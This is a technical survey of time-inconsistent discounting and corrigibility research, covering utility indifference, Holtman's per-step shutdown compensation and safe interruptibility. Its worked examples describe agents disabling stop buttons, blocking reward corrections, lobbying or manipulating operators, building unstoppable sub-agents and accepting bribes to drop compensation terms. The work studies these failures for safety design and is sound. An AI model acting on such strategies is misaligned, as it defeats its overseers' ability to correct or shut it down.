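Everitt and Hutter define the value of a policy π after a partial history h as E[U | h, π], the expected utility of the complete history given what has happened so far. The value at the start is the average of these later values, with each h weighted by its probability. If a different continuation were better after some h the agent might reach, planning to switch at h would have raised the starting value, so the original plan would not have been the best. A whole-history agent therefore uses observations to learn which branch of its plan it is on, but has no reason to change the plan because of them.

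A per-step agent usually restarts its sum of rewards at each step. At step k it maximises rₖ + d(1)rₖ₊₁ + d(2)rₖ₊₂ + …, where d(n) is the weight on a reward n steps away. Leaving out past rewards doesn't affect its choices, since no later action can change them. But the weight on a reward at step t changes from d(t) at the start to d(t − k) at step k, so the ratio between the weights on two future rewards may have changed.

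Exponential discounting keeps the weights on future rewards in proportion. Since γᵗ⁻ᵏ = γᵗ/γᵏ, restarting the discounting at step k multiplies every remaining weight by 1/γᵏ, which changes no ranking. Dividing each reward by γᵗ, as in the difference construction, doesn't create time inconsistency either, because at step k every future change in the provisional score has the same weight.

Restarting can cause a reversal even without discounting if the utility isn't a sum. Suppose the risk-averse agent that maximises the expected square root of its total reward will collect 16 and then choose between a certain 4 and an even chance of 0 or 9. At the start it plans to gamble, because (√16 + √25)/2 = 4.5 is more than √20 ≈ 4.47. If it forgets the 16 and restarts, it takes the certain 4, because √4 = 2 is more than (√0 + √9)/2 = 1.5.

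### Which discounts are consistent

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, let the agent use a different list of weights at each age. Write dₖ(t) for the weight that the agent gives at age k to a reward at time t. They prove that the agent never changes its plans, in any environment, exactly when for each k there is a number αₖ such that

dₖ(t) = αₖd₁(t) for every t from k onwards.

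Proportional weights rank the remaining options identically, so the condition is sufficient for time consistency. It is also necessary. Suppose an agent's only choice is between a reward at one time and a reward at another, with the sizes set so that the agent is indifferent at the start. A consistent agent must still be indifferent later, so the ratio of the two weights can't have changed.

If the weights depend only on delay, the agent is time consistent only if each weight is the same fraction γ of the one before, which is exponential discounting. *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent* (2008) credits the continuous-time version of this result to the economist Robert Strotz. If the weights depend on the date instead, any list of weights is time consistent as long as the agent keeps using the same list. For example, an agent that counts every reward equally up to step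 1,000 and ignores all later rewards is consistent.

An agent that always looks a fixed number of steps ahead is not time-consistent. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that can collect a single reward whenever it likes, worth 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. If it counts only the current step and the next one, it always prefers to wait one more step, so it never collects the reward. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 collects the reward at the third step, where its discounted value from the start is about 0.61, compared with 0.6 at the second step and 0.58 at the fourth.

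Small departures from the condition have limited effects. Lattimore and Hutter show that the value the starting agent loses through later changes of plan is at most the sum of the differences between the weights used at different ages. Rounding errors in γ are therefore harmless over a short run. But the bound is nearly tight, and in their worst case the agent loses almost δ times the number of steps when the weights differ by δ at every step. The bound also doesn't rule out particular actions. If accepting shutdown and refusing it have nearly the same value under the objective, the agent may switch to refusing with only a small loss of value.

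### A promise to accept shutdown

Suppose a designer averages two discounted sums of the same rewards, one with a discount factor of 0.5 and the other with 0.9. The weight on a reward n steps away is (0.5ⁿ + 0.9ⁿ)/2, or 1, 0.7, 0.53 and 0.427 for delays of 0 to 3 steps. The agent can choose a reward of 10 at step 2 or 13 at step 3.

| When the agent compares them | 10 at step 2 | 13 at step 3 | Restarted agent prefers |
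|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | 5.3 | 5.55 | 13 |
| Step 1 | 7 | 6.89 | 10 |
| Step 2 | 10 | 9.1 | 10 |

A whole-history agent keeps the weights from the first row, so it still compares 5.3 with 5.55 at step 2 and waits for the 13.

Now suppose the robot's operators ask it at step 2 to shut down. If it obeys, it earns 13 at step 3, when the operators confirm a clean shutdown. If it finishes its current job instead, it earns 10 immediately. At step 0 its best plan is to obey, so it can truthfully promise to do so. But at step 2 it finishes the job, although nothing unexpected has happened.

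Swapping the rewards creates a problem that is harder to notice. If obeying earns 10 at once and carrying on earns 13 a step later, the restarted robot obeys at step 2. But at step 0 it would rather carry on, and if it foresees that it will obey, it would give up as much as 0.25 in value to disable its stop button beforehand. Testers who pressed the button only at step 2 would see the robot obey, provided it had no earlier chance to tamper.

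Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, argue that a capable agent might go further to control its later choices. It might reduce its future self's intelligence or corrupt the information that reaches it. It might also rewrite its own utility function. If it discounts a delay of t by 1/(1 + t), it can replace this with 1/(1 + t + m), where m is the time since the rewrite. Each date then keeps a fixed weight, as it does for a whole-history agent. The argument is theoretical, and Miller and Yampolskiy list several reasons why an agent might not make the change, including safeguards against self-modification. Still, it suggests that a designer can't count on a time-inconsistent objective staying as written.

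### Combining goals with different discount factors

Averaging two discounted sums seems a natural way to combine two goals, and Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, shows why it leads to trouble. In Pitis's example, an agent either works or plays at each step. Work earns 0.3, discounted at 0.9, and play earns 0.5, discounted at 0.5. Adding the two discounted sums gives these totals:

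| Plan | Total value at the start |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play once and then work. After one step, a restarted agent faces the same table and plays again. It plays at every step and ends up with the worst of the four plans.

Pitis proves that no Markov way of combining the goals avoids this in general. The combined preference must obey the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, be time-consistent, and be indifferent between two plans whenever every individual goal is. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that the combined value is a weighted sum, w₁V₁ + w₂V₂, plus a constant. One step earlier, each goal discounts its own future value, giving w₁γ₁V₁ + w₂γ₂V₂. For a Markov preference, this must equal γ(w₁V₁ + w₂V₂) for some joint discount γ. If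 both weights are non-zero and V₁ and V₂ can vary separately, this requires γ₁ = γ₂ = γ. Letting the discounts depend on the state and action doesn't help, since the same argument applies to each state and action.

The agent can avoid this inconsistency by remembering how much each goal has already been discounted. Pitis adds a weight for each goal to the state and multiplies it at every step by γᵢ/γ, the goal's discount factor divided by the joint one. With a joint discount factor of 0.9, the weight on work stays at 1, while the weight on play falls to 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.556 after one step. Playing again is then worth 0.556 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 3 ≈ 2.98, less than the 3 from working, so the agent keeps to its plan. If the discount factors are constant, the agent only needs to store the number of elapsed steps, which determines every weight. If they vary with states and actions, it has to store the running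 products.

The repair needs less memory than storing a full history, but the theorem doesn't determine the joint discount. Pitis mentions using the highest individual discount but treats the choice as an open normative question.

A larger problem is that the agent always acts on the preferences it held at the first step, and under those preferences the weight on the less patient goal shrinks toward zero relative to the other. If a designer discounts obedience at 0.99 and performance at 0.999, then after 1,000 steps obedience has about a ten-thousandth of its original relative weight, even though the agent is consistent throughout. A designer who wants both goals to keep their relative importance should give them the same discount, in which case a Markov combination exists.

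Pitis also proposes deliberately giving up some consistency. One option resets the stored weights every N steps. Another, *historical discounting*, gradually reduces the influence of earlier preferences. In Pitis's example, an agent's taste for play shifts over ten steps towards playing occasionally. With full consistency, the agent plays once and then works forever, which is worth 3.200 by its original preferences but ignores the new ones. With a fading factor of 0.9, it eventually plays every ten steps and loses only 0.095 by the original preferences. With no memory of earlier preferences, it loses 0.565. In this small example, then, the agent can adapt to changed preferences without losing much by the original standard.

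### What "optimal" means for an inconsistent agent

Under non-exponential discounting, "optimal policy" has more than one meaning. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) defines three. A *resolute* policy maximises the discounted sum as calculated at the start and keeps to that plan. A *naive* policy makes the best plan from the current moment at each step, ignoring that it may not follow that plan later. A *sophisticated* policy chooses the best current action given what it will actually do later.

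Their example is a person who weights a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + t). Joining a gym gives a reward of −1, exercising at the next step gives −16, and the benefit a step later gives 30. At the start, joining and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than going home, worth 0. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

| Policy | At the gym | Robot that earns 13 for obeying and 10 for finishing its job |
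|---|---|---|
| Resolute | joins and exercises | obeys |
| Naive | joins, then goes home | plans to obey, then finishes the job |
| Sophisticated | doesn't join | expects to finish the job, and would pay at step 0 for a lock that forces it to obey |

With exponential discounting, resolute, naive and sophisticated policies are all the same as ordinary optimal policies. With any other discount, a theorem about maximising a whole-history utility carries over only to the resolute policy. That policy may have to act differently in the same state at different times, and Skalse and Abate prove that some environments have no stationary resolute policy. An algorithm that produces only stationary policies may therefore be unable to find the policy the theorem describes. Naive and sophisticated policies can always be stationary if every run must end within a fixed number of steps.

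Sophistication doesn't fully determine behaviour either. Lattimore and Hutter treat the agent at each step as a separate player in a game, and prove that there is always a policy from which no single player gains by deviating. Their example of the agent that waits forever has two such policies. In one, the agent stops at the first step and gets 1/2, and in the other it stops at the second and gets 2/3. They regard this ambiguity as another reason to choose a consistent discount.

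### When someone can change the goal

An agent's preferences also change if someone replaces its reward function, even when the discount is exponential. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) compares three ways to calculate the value of an agent rewriting its own utility function. The *hedonistic* value function scores each future step with the utility function the agent has by then. The *ignorant* one uses the current utility function and assumes that the agent will keep following its current policy. The *realistic* one also uses the current utility function, but accounts for how the agent will act after the change.

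The same calculations apply when operators make the change. Suppose the robot has ten steps left, can move one crate per step, and earns a reward of 1 for each crate it moves. Its operators are about to replace this reward with a reward of 1 for each step it spends in the charging dock. The robot can spend one step blocking the update.

| Value function | Value of allowing the update | Value of blocking it | Choice |
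|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 10, from sitting in the dock | 9 | allows |
| Ignorant | 10, from crates it wrongly expects to move | 9 | allows |
| Realistic | 0, since it will move no crates | 9 | blocks |

Only the realistic agent protects its present goal. The hedonistic agent accepts this update because the new goal is easy to achieve, but it would do better still by giving itself a utility function that always returns the maximum. Everitt and colleagues prove that this rewrite is optimal for it, and give the example of a chess program that discovers a bug that lets it set its own utility to 1. The ignorant agent is indifferent to self-modification itself, and may damage itself by accident because it doesn't foresee how the change will affect its behaviour.

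They prove that any policy the realistic agent adopts remains optimal by its original utility, at least on the histories that actually occur. This is stronger than the result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), which they point out shows only that some optimal policy leaves the utility unchanged. The theorem assumes that neither utilities nor the agent's beliefs about the environment depend on the modifications. It doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the observations used to calculate its utility.

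This kind of consistency can be a defect for the designer. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic agent will resist its designers if they try to correct a mistaken utility. An agent with one fixed whole-history utility is realistic in this sense, so it accepts a correction only if doing so is worthwhile under that utility.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the choice with a grid of rocks and diamonds. The agent starts with a mistaken reward for collecting rocks, which changes to a reward for diamonds if the agent passes the user. An agent that judges outcomes by its current reward and foresees the change avoids the user and collects rocks. If it ignores how the change will affect its later behaviour, it has no reason to avoid the user and collects diamonds as intended. This requires that rewards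 depend only on the state of the world, and that the stored reward function doesn't itself affect that state. The agent that accepts correction is the time-inconsistent one, and it might carry rocks to the goal before the correction and remove them afterwards.

The learning algorithm may affect which behaviour a trained agent shows. The same paper cites analyses suggesting that Q-learning may naturally ignore future changes to its reward, while some variants of SARSA, which learns from the actions the agent actually takes, may account for those changes.

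### Discounting in language-model agents

Language-model agents carry out tasks over many turns, such as calls to a calendar or an email program. They often receive a reward only at the end, and *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes a discount factor of γ = 1 as standard for training them. A lower γ favours short attempts. Suppose success earns a reward of 1, and one approach succeeds 90 per cent of the time in 20 turns while another succeeds 60 per cent of the time in 10. Without discounting, the slower approach is better. At γ = 0.95, the expected discounted reward at the first turn is 0.9 × 0.95¹⁹ ≈ 0.34 for the slower approach and 0.6 × 0.95⁹ ≈ 0.38 for the quicker one.

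*ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in a training method that scores attempts in two ways. The first compares the undiscounted total scores of whole attempts. The second credits each turn with the rewards from that turn onwards, restarting the discount at each turn. The two pursue the same objective only when γ = 1. Otherwise, the whole-history score and the per-step score are mismatched, though this is not a preference reversal, since exponential discounting is consistent over time.

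They trained models of three sizes on AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday applications, with three runs per setting:

| Model size (parameters) | Tasks completed, γ = 1 | Tasks completed, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 71.5% | 68.5% |
| 9 billion | 78.2% | 68.2% |
| 35 billion | 78.7% | 65.1% |

With γ = 0.95, the smallest model's attempts were 9 per cent shorter and the middle model's 20 per cent shorter than under a standard method that gives every turn of an attempt the same credit. With γ = 1, lengths stayed close to that method's. With discounting, the smallest model's success rate fell by about 3 percentage points, slightly more than the standard deviation of 2.5 points between its discounted runs, while the larger models' rates fell by about 10 and 13.5 points. The drops were mostly on medium and hard tasks. On hard tasks, the middle model's average attempt fell from 31 turns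 to 24 with discounting, and its success rate fell from 19.4 to 9.8 per cent.

Ma and colleagues explain the effect with a short proof. Inserting a turn that changes nothing delays every later reward by one step, which reduces those rewards' contribution to each earlier turn's credit by a fraction 1 − γ. At γ = 0.95, the reduction is 5 per cent per inserted turn, whatever the turn was for. A turn spent asking a person for permission would cause the same reduction, unless asking were itself rewarded.

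Other experiments found milder effects, often with weaker discounting. *IterResearch* (2025) reports that γ = 0.995 shortened a research agent's attempts by 5.7 per cent. Over 30 turns, that discount leaves 86 per cent of a final reward, whereas 0.95 leaves 21 per cent. In *GEM* (2025), lower discount factors led a model to guess a number between 1 and 50 by binary search, the fastest method. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found shorter answers with no loss of accuracy, but it reports only discounted runs whose training accuracy matched the undiscounted run's. It also warns that heavier discounting can favour short answers over correct ones. Discounting can be a reasonable way to save time, but the agent no longer maximises the undiscounted score.

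### Signs of an inconsistent objective

Each of these signs is a reason to compare the best plan at the start with the agent's preferred choice at every later step:

- The weight on a reward depends on its delay, and the ratio between successive weights isn't constant. In the shutdown example, the ratios are 0.7, 0.757 and 0.806.
- The agent plans over a window of fixed length that moves forward with it.
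- The objective combines goals with different discount factors, but the state contains neither a clock nor stored weights.
- The agent applies a square root, a threshold or another non-linear function to the rewards still to come, and leaves out those it has already collected.
- An impact penalty uses a baseline that resets at each step.
- One part of the training scores whole histories, while another discounts from each step with γ below 1.
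- The agent would pay to restrict its own later choices, or to disable a button that it would later obey.
- Someone can change the reward, but the safety proof doesn't specify which reward the agent uses to judge the future, or whether it foresees the change.

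## Translating corrigibility by compensation

An agent that expects to achieve more by carrying on than by shutting down has a reason to block its stop button. Utility indifference removes that reason by adding a *compensation term* to the objective when someone presses the button, so that the agent does equally well whether or not it is pressed. Researchers have formalized this idea both as a whole-history utility and as a per-step reward, and the two versions have different faults.

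### Indifference to an event

Armstrong's 2010 proposal starts with a person holding a detonator, ready to destroy an AI if it turns against people. An AI that planned to do so would first take control of the detonator or the person. If it didn't care whether the explosives went off, taking control would only make its plan harder.

To make an agent indifferent to an event X, which comes out as 1 or 0, Armstrong groups possible worlds by their history h up to X. Let U₁(h) be the expected utility of the worlds in a group where X = 1, and U₀(h) that of the worlds where X = 0. The new utility v equals the old utility u, except where X = 1:

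v = u − U₁(h) + U₀(h).

The average of v over those worlds is U₁(h) − U₁(h) + U₀(h) = U₀(h), the same as in worlds where X = 0. Armstrong proves that the probability that X = 1 then has no effect on the agent's decisions before X. The designer must be able to change u but doesn't need to understand it.

Armstrong recommends tying X to something like a quantum measurement, because if the agent could work out in advance that X will be 1, it would have to calculate U₀(h) over impossible worlds, which means dividing zero by zero. An agent that rewrites itself has no obvious reason to drop the correction, since applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once. But the agent might instead raise the value of defecting in worlds where X never happens.

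### The formula for a shutdown button

Soares and colleagues first show why a fixed payment for shutting down doesn't work. If the payment is too low, the agent will pay to prevent a press. If it is too high, the agent will try to cause one, perhaps by doing harm on purpose so that the programmers reach for the button. They therefore calculate the payment from the agent's first action a₁:

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press, a₁] − E[U_S | press, a₁].

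The agent gets U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S + f(a₁) if someone does. Suppose normal operation is worth 10 and shutting down is worth 4. Without compensation, an agent that assigns a 50 per cent chance to a press expects 7, and would give up as much as 3 to prevent the press. With a compensation of 6, it gets 10 in both cases and would give up nothing to prevent it.

The formula meets the first desideratum, shutting down on request, because f doesn't depend on the final action and so can't change which final action is best. It also meets the fifth, normal behaviour otherwise, but in an odd way, because before the observation the agent acts like a U_N-maximiser that is certain nobody will press the button.

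That certainty is why the formula fails the fourth desideratum, on sub-agents. Suppose the agent is building a machine, and leaving out the machine's stop function saves 0.1. The machine would then keep running after a press, which lowers U_S from 4 to −1,000 and raises the compensation from 6 to 1,010.1. The agent gets 10.1 whether or not the button is pressed, so it leaves out the stop function. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however small the saving and however great the damage.

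The second and third desiderata, on preventing and causing a press, fail for a different reason. In the paper's example, U_N is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An agent that just watches the coin expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button on tails. The button then goes unpressed only on heads, so E[U_N | no press] is 10, and the compensation raises the tails cases to 10 as well. The agent now expects 10 with the arm, so it builds it. By the same reasoning, it would remove a mechanism that pressed the button on heads.

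Soares and colleagues call this managing the news. It happens because f depends on the first action but not on the coin, so the agent receives compensation for an average it can manipulate. Armstrong's formula groups worlds by h, everything that happened before X. If the coin lands before the press, and a press isn't certain, h already includes tails and the compensation brings the agent only up to 0. Soares and colleagues note that in a model with many steps, f would need terms for every partial history.

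### Holtman's per-step version

Holtman pays a reward at each step and switches formula according to the state of the button:

| Button | Reward for the step |
|---|---|
| not pressed | R_N |
| just pressed | R_S + f_c |
| pressed earlier | R_S |

The compensation depends on the state x at the moment of the press:

f_c(x) = V_N(x) − V_S(x).

V_N(x) is the discounted return that an agent maximising the normal reward R_N would expect from x onwards, and V_S(x) is the same for the shutdown reward R_S. With the compensation f_c(x) = V_N(x) − V_S(x), an agent that has just seen the button pressed expects V_S(x) + f_c(x) = V_N(x), the same return it would expect if there were no button. Before the press, it plans as an agent maximising R_N alone would. After the press, no action can change f_c(x), so it maximises R_S.

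The reward has to distinguish "just pressed" from "pressed earlier", or the agent would collect the compensation at every step. Holtman's world states make this possible because they record their own past. For the button alone, a marker with three values would be enough if the state also contains everything that V_N and V_S depend on.

The reward is dynamics-dependent because V_N and V_S are calculated from the environment's transition probabilities. Holtman's example is an agent that runs a car factory and can build 10 petrol or 10 electric cars per step. A petrol car earns 2 before the press and −2 after it, while an electric car always earns 1. If the press comes at the end of step 6 in a run of 25 steps, 19 steps remain. Carrying on would earn 20 per step and complying earns 10, so with γ = 0.9 the compensation is

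10 × (1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9¹⁸) ≈ 86.5.

If the same factory could build 15 electric cars per step, the gap would be 5 per step and the compensation about 43. A designer who still used a constant 86.5 would give the agent a reason to get the button pressed sooner.

A learning agent can use an estimated model instead of the true probabilities, but the compensation and the agent's plans should then come from the same model. If a separate estimator underestimates V_N by 3, the agent has a reason to give up as much as 3 units of value to avoid the press.

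### Discounting the compensation

Someone translating a whole-history formula into per-step rewards can easily forget to adjust the compensation for the step at which the agent receives it. Suppose again that a run is worth 10 without a press and 4 with one, where both values are discounted sums counted from the start of the run. If the agent receives the difference of 6 as a reward at step 5 and γ = 0.9, that reward adds only 6 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 3.54 to the return. A run with a press is then worth 4 + 3.54 = 7.54, so at the start the agent would give up as much as 2.46 in discounted return to block the press.

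The error grows as the press comes later. With the same two values, the agent would give up as much as 3.91 to block a press at step 10 and as much as 5.27 to block one at step 20.

To be worth 6 at the start, the reward at step 5 has to be 6/0.9⁵ ≈ 10.16. This is the difference construction again, with the whole change in score at the press. Holtman's f_c doesn't need this division because V_N and V_S are already measured from the press. Here they are about 16.94 and 6.77, with a difference of 10.16. Dividing that by 0.9⁵ a second time would produce the opposite fault, because the run with a press would be worth 14.16 and the agent would give up as much as 4.16 to cause one.

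The values also have to use the agent's own discount factor. In the factory, an agent that doesn't discount loses 190 over the 19 remaining steps, so a compensation of 86.5, calculated with γ = 0.9, would cover less than half of that.

### Lobbying and bribes in a simulated factory

Holtman simulated the car factory with an agent that plans perfectly. Without lobbying, people press the button at the end of step 6. In any step, the agent can build 9 petrol cars instead of 10 and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later button press. A setting called lobbying power determines how many steps each lobbying action moves the button press.

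Without f_c, the agent lobbied at every lobbying power above zero that Holtman tried. At a power of 0.2, one lobbying action let it build petrol cars for one extra step. At a power of 2, it lobbied about every other step, and the button was never pressed. With f_c, the agent built petrol cars for six steps and then switched to electric ones at all five powers shown, from 0.2 to 5.

Holtman also tried balancing the rewards by hand. With the reward for an electric car after the button press raised to exactly 2, the agent stopped lobbying. At 1.5 it lobbied for a later press, and at 2.5 for an earlier one. The reward has to be right before the agent starts, because an agent that knows people will set it later can also lobby to influence their choice.

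Indifference makes the agent a poor planner in one respect, because it ignores a ban that it can predict. When Holtman let it give up a step of production to double its petrol output, it did so at step 5, one step before the button press, and used the new line once. The upgrade would be sensible in a run where it became available earlier.

The agent could also lose its compensation term. In another run, a visitor offered it free petrol cars just before step 3 if it would replace f_c with zero. It refused 4 cars but accepted 6, and its successor then lobbied to delay the press. A small offer was enough because the delay itself doesn't change the original reward. By accepting, the agent expects to lose only the few cars that its successor will give up while lobbying.

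A penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function raised the price to 5,006 cars. Holtman warns against making the penalty larger, because the agent might then divert resources to guarding its reward function against giant meteorites, or pay off anyone who threatened to tamper with it, even if the threat was barely credible.

### Where the utility function sits

Holtman argues that part of the negative result in Soares and colleagues' paper comes from their model, which puts the utility function outside the world, where nothing can alter it. Because the function is never at risk, an agent in that model can't show any interest in preserving its shutdown behaviour by protecting the function. Holtman stores the reward function in the world state, where the agent or anything else might change it.

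The claim holds for the agent's own reward function. Holtman proves that if there is any chance the button will be pressed, the agent prefers keeping R_S intact to an otherwise equivalent action that changes it in a way that matters. In the simulation, the agent would change the shutdown reward for a petrol car from −2 to 0.5, which still leaves electric cars better, but not to 1 or more.

The old problem remains for everything else that shutdown depends on. In one run, some process will disable electric production at step 10, and the agent can prevent this at step 3 by giving up one car. With f_c alone it doesn't, so it soon has nothing useful to do after the button press. In another run, the agent can build a second petrol line run by a sub-agent. A line that obeys stop signals takes the same resources to build as one that ignores them, and the agent is indifferent between the two.

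The difference arises because V_S(x) in the formula is what an agent with an intact R_S could achieve from x. If the electric line is gone, the actual agent's shutdown value and V_S(x) fall together, and the compensation makes up the loss. If something has corrupted R_S, the actual agent does worse than V_S(x), and nothing makes up that loss. Moving the reward function into the world therefore fixes one part of the fourth desideratum but leaves the part about sub-agents unsolved, as it was in Soares and colleagues' work.

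Holtman's remedy is to apply a penalty of 10,000 before the press whenever V_S falls below a threshold. The agent then saves the electric line and builds the stoppable sub-agent. Scaling the compensation down to 0.9f_c also makes the agent choose the stoppable line, but brings back some lobbying because the agent now gives a little weight to what happens after the press.

Even the penalty doesn't apply to a sub-agent that builds only petrol engines, since R_S counts finished cars. For such cases, Holtman relies on the expectation that advanced agents will want helpers they can redirect. This is plausible for an agent unsure of its future tasks, but unproven.

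### Going round the button

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how easily an agent can escape a compensation term that covers only some of its options. Carey's agent is learning what a person values, but has a 10 per cent chance of starting with a sign error in its reward function. In half of those cases the error leads to a loss of 50, so the expected loss is 2.5, which exceeds the agent's maximum gain of 2. The person can stop the agent only in states where it is hard-coded to obey.

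A large fixed reward for shutting down makes the agent shut down even when it has no error, and the person gains nothing. Carey then sets the shutdown reward equal to what the agent would expect from carrying on once it has reached a state with a button. If the agent would lose a trivial amount by avoiding that state, it goes there and obeys, and the person can benefit. If it would gain a trivial amount, perhaps because it can reuse the button's parts, it avoids that state, and no instructions from the person can give a positive expected result.

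Holtman's factory has the same sensitivity. The agent left the button alone when pressing or disabling it cut that step's production by 1 per cent, was indifferent when doing so made no difference to production, and pressed or disabled it when doing so raised production by 1 per cent. Holtman proposes designing the button so that interfering with it uses up real resources. For example, the agent might need a steady supply of signed permission messages from a guarded operations centre, and treat silence as a press.

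One could instead compensate the agent for the best it could get by avoiding shutdown altogether. Carey objects that the agent would then be exactly indifferent, which leaves its choice undefined. Letting the person break ties doesn't help much, because the agent would be indifferent wherever shutdown was possible and would end up deferring to the person on everything.

### A weak guarantee

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, work out what indifference guarantees. They call an agent *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions. It shuts down whenever a person tells it to. It keeps the person *vigilant*, meaning the person asks for shutdown whenever letting the agent continue would be worse for them. It is also *cautious*, meaning that shutting it down does no harm on average. A *weakly* instructable agent has to obey only the requests that arise under its policy, so it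 might ignore a request made in circumstances where the person wouldn't normally make one.

They prove that utility indifference produces a weakly instructable agent if the penalty for not shutting down is large enough and four things are true:

- Every first move that is best for the normal objective, given no shutdown request, leaves the person vigilant.
- Every such move also leaves the agent able to obey.
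- Every instruction has some chance of being given, whatever the agent does.
- Shutting down is never harmful on average.

The proof uses Soares and colleagues' result that the agent's first move is the best one given no request. The first two conditions then provide vigilance and the ability to obey, and the penalty makes obeying the best second move. The unstoppable machine from the earlier example violates the second condition, so the theorem does not apply to it.

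Making an agent indifferent to a shutdown request also doesn't ensure that the request reflects what the person wants. In Carey and Everitt's counterexample, the person would prefer shutdown half the time, but may fail to ask for it if the agent manipulates them. The agent earns more of its normal reward by manipulating them, for reasons unrelated to the request, so compensation doesn't discourage the manipulation. The person ends up with an average utility of −1/4, when shutting down would have given 0.

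A variant called *causal indifference*, which Taylor proposed in 2016, handles sub-agents better. It adds two expected rewards, the agent's normal reward if someone set the request to "continue" and its shutdown reward if someone set it to "stop". The unstoppable machine still raises the first by 0.1 but lowers the second by 1,004, so the agent includes the stop function. Carey and Everitt prove that this version can be fully instructable. It requires only that *some* policy obeys, not that the agent can still obey after every tempting first move. It still relies on the vigilance assumption, and it also fails the manipulation example.

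Causal indifference is also easy to translate. Its objective is, up to a factor of 2, the ordinary expected reward in an environment where a fair coin that the agent can't influence decides the request. A designer who can train the agent in such an environment needs one bit of memory for the request and no compensation term.

### What is left of the five desiderata

In the proofs, Holtman assumes that the agent always has a best action that leaves its reward function unchanged. Holtman also assumes that neither the rewards nor the environment's behavior depends on which reward function the agent is running.

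Holtman found the third assumption necessary while trying to prove the theorem without it. Suppose the agent builds a device that detects an agent running R_S alone and sabotages its electric cars. The device never harms the real agent, which runs the full reward, but it lowers V_S(x) and so raises the compensation. In the simulation, the agent built the device and then lobbied for an earlier press to collect the extra compensation sooner. In a revised term, Holtman calculates both values for agents that store the full reward function but act on only one part of it, so the device has nothing to detect. The proof then needs only the assumption that the reward function survives.

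| Desideratum | Soares and colleagues | Holtman | Further assumptions for Holtman's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shut down when pressed | met | met | none |
| 2. Don't prevent a press | fails after good news | met with conditions | interfering with the button costs something, and R_N gives no separate reason to do it |
| 3. Don't cause a press | fails after bad news | met with conditions | the same |
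| 4. Stoppable sub-agents and successors | fails | partly met | the added penalty for sub-agents on the main task, and an unproved tendency for the rest |
| 5. Otherwise behave normally | met, as if no press could come | met, apart from the added penalty | none |

The coin example shows how much the conditions on the third row matter. Holtman let the agent either build the usual 10 cars or gamble on building 20 or none. The agent could also build an arm, using no resources, that would press the button if it lost the gamble. Under the older formula, the agent gambled even with a 30 per cent chance of winning. With f_c, it based the decision only on the odds and refused at 40 per cent. At 60 per cent, it gambled and built the arm because doing so took no resources, so it could still cause the button to be pressed.

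Holtman also tested two ways of extending the older formula to many steps. Keeping the condition "no press" made the compensation undefined whenever the agent could foresee the press with certainty, which is Armstrong's division by zero. Dropping the condition meant valuing the step before the press twice, so that 9 petrol cars counted as +18 under R_N and −18 under R_S. The difference of 36 became an unintended bonus at the press, and agents with enough lobbying power made the press happen sooner to get it.

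### Learning algorithms that ignore interruptions

Orseau and Armstrong achieve indifference without changing the reward. They treat an interruption as a change to the agent's action, not as an event in its environment. When an operator interrupts, a fixed policy chooses the action instead with some probability. This probability approaches 1 over time but stays below 1 so that the agent can still explore. An algorithm is *safely interruptible* if what it learns approaches the policy that would be best without any further interruptions. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that operators can override any policy in this way. Algorithms differ in whether the overriding changes what the agent learns.

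In one of Orseau and Armstrong's examples, an agent can earn 0.9 per step by staying where it is, or 1 per step by moving to a second state, where operators sometimes force it to take an action that earns nothing. With γ = 0.5, staying is worth 1.8, and moving is worth 2 if operators never interrupt. If they interrupt at least half the time, moving is worth at most 1.75, but a safely interruptible agent should still learn to move.

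Q-learning is safely interruptible, but Sarsa isn't. Both update their estimate for an action using the reward plus the estimated value of what comes next. Q-learning uses the value of the best next action, whatever the agent then does. Sarsa uses the value of the action the agent actually takes, including forced ones, so interruptions lower its estimates. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if it instead uses an action drawn from its own policy. The proofs for Q-learning and this modified Sarsa require a finite environment in which the agent can get from any state to any other and keeps trying every action. Orseau and Armstrong also construct an idealised agent that is safely interruptible in every deterministic environment a computer could simulate.

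The usual explanation is that Q-learning is *off-policy*, meaning that it can learn about one policy while following another. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, gives this explanation and lists Sarsa and policy-gradient methods as unsafe. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that it is wrong, since the repaired Sarsa is on-policy and still ignores interruptions. What matters is how an algorithm estimates the future:

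| Estimate of the future | Example | Response to interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| best next action | Q-learning | ignores them |
| next action drawn from the agent's own policy | repaired Sarsa | ignores them |
| next action actually performed | Sarsa | may avoid states where they happen |
| total reward of whole runs | evolution strategies | may avoid those states, and may also adapt its policy so as not to trigger them |

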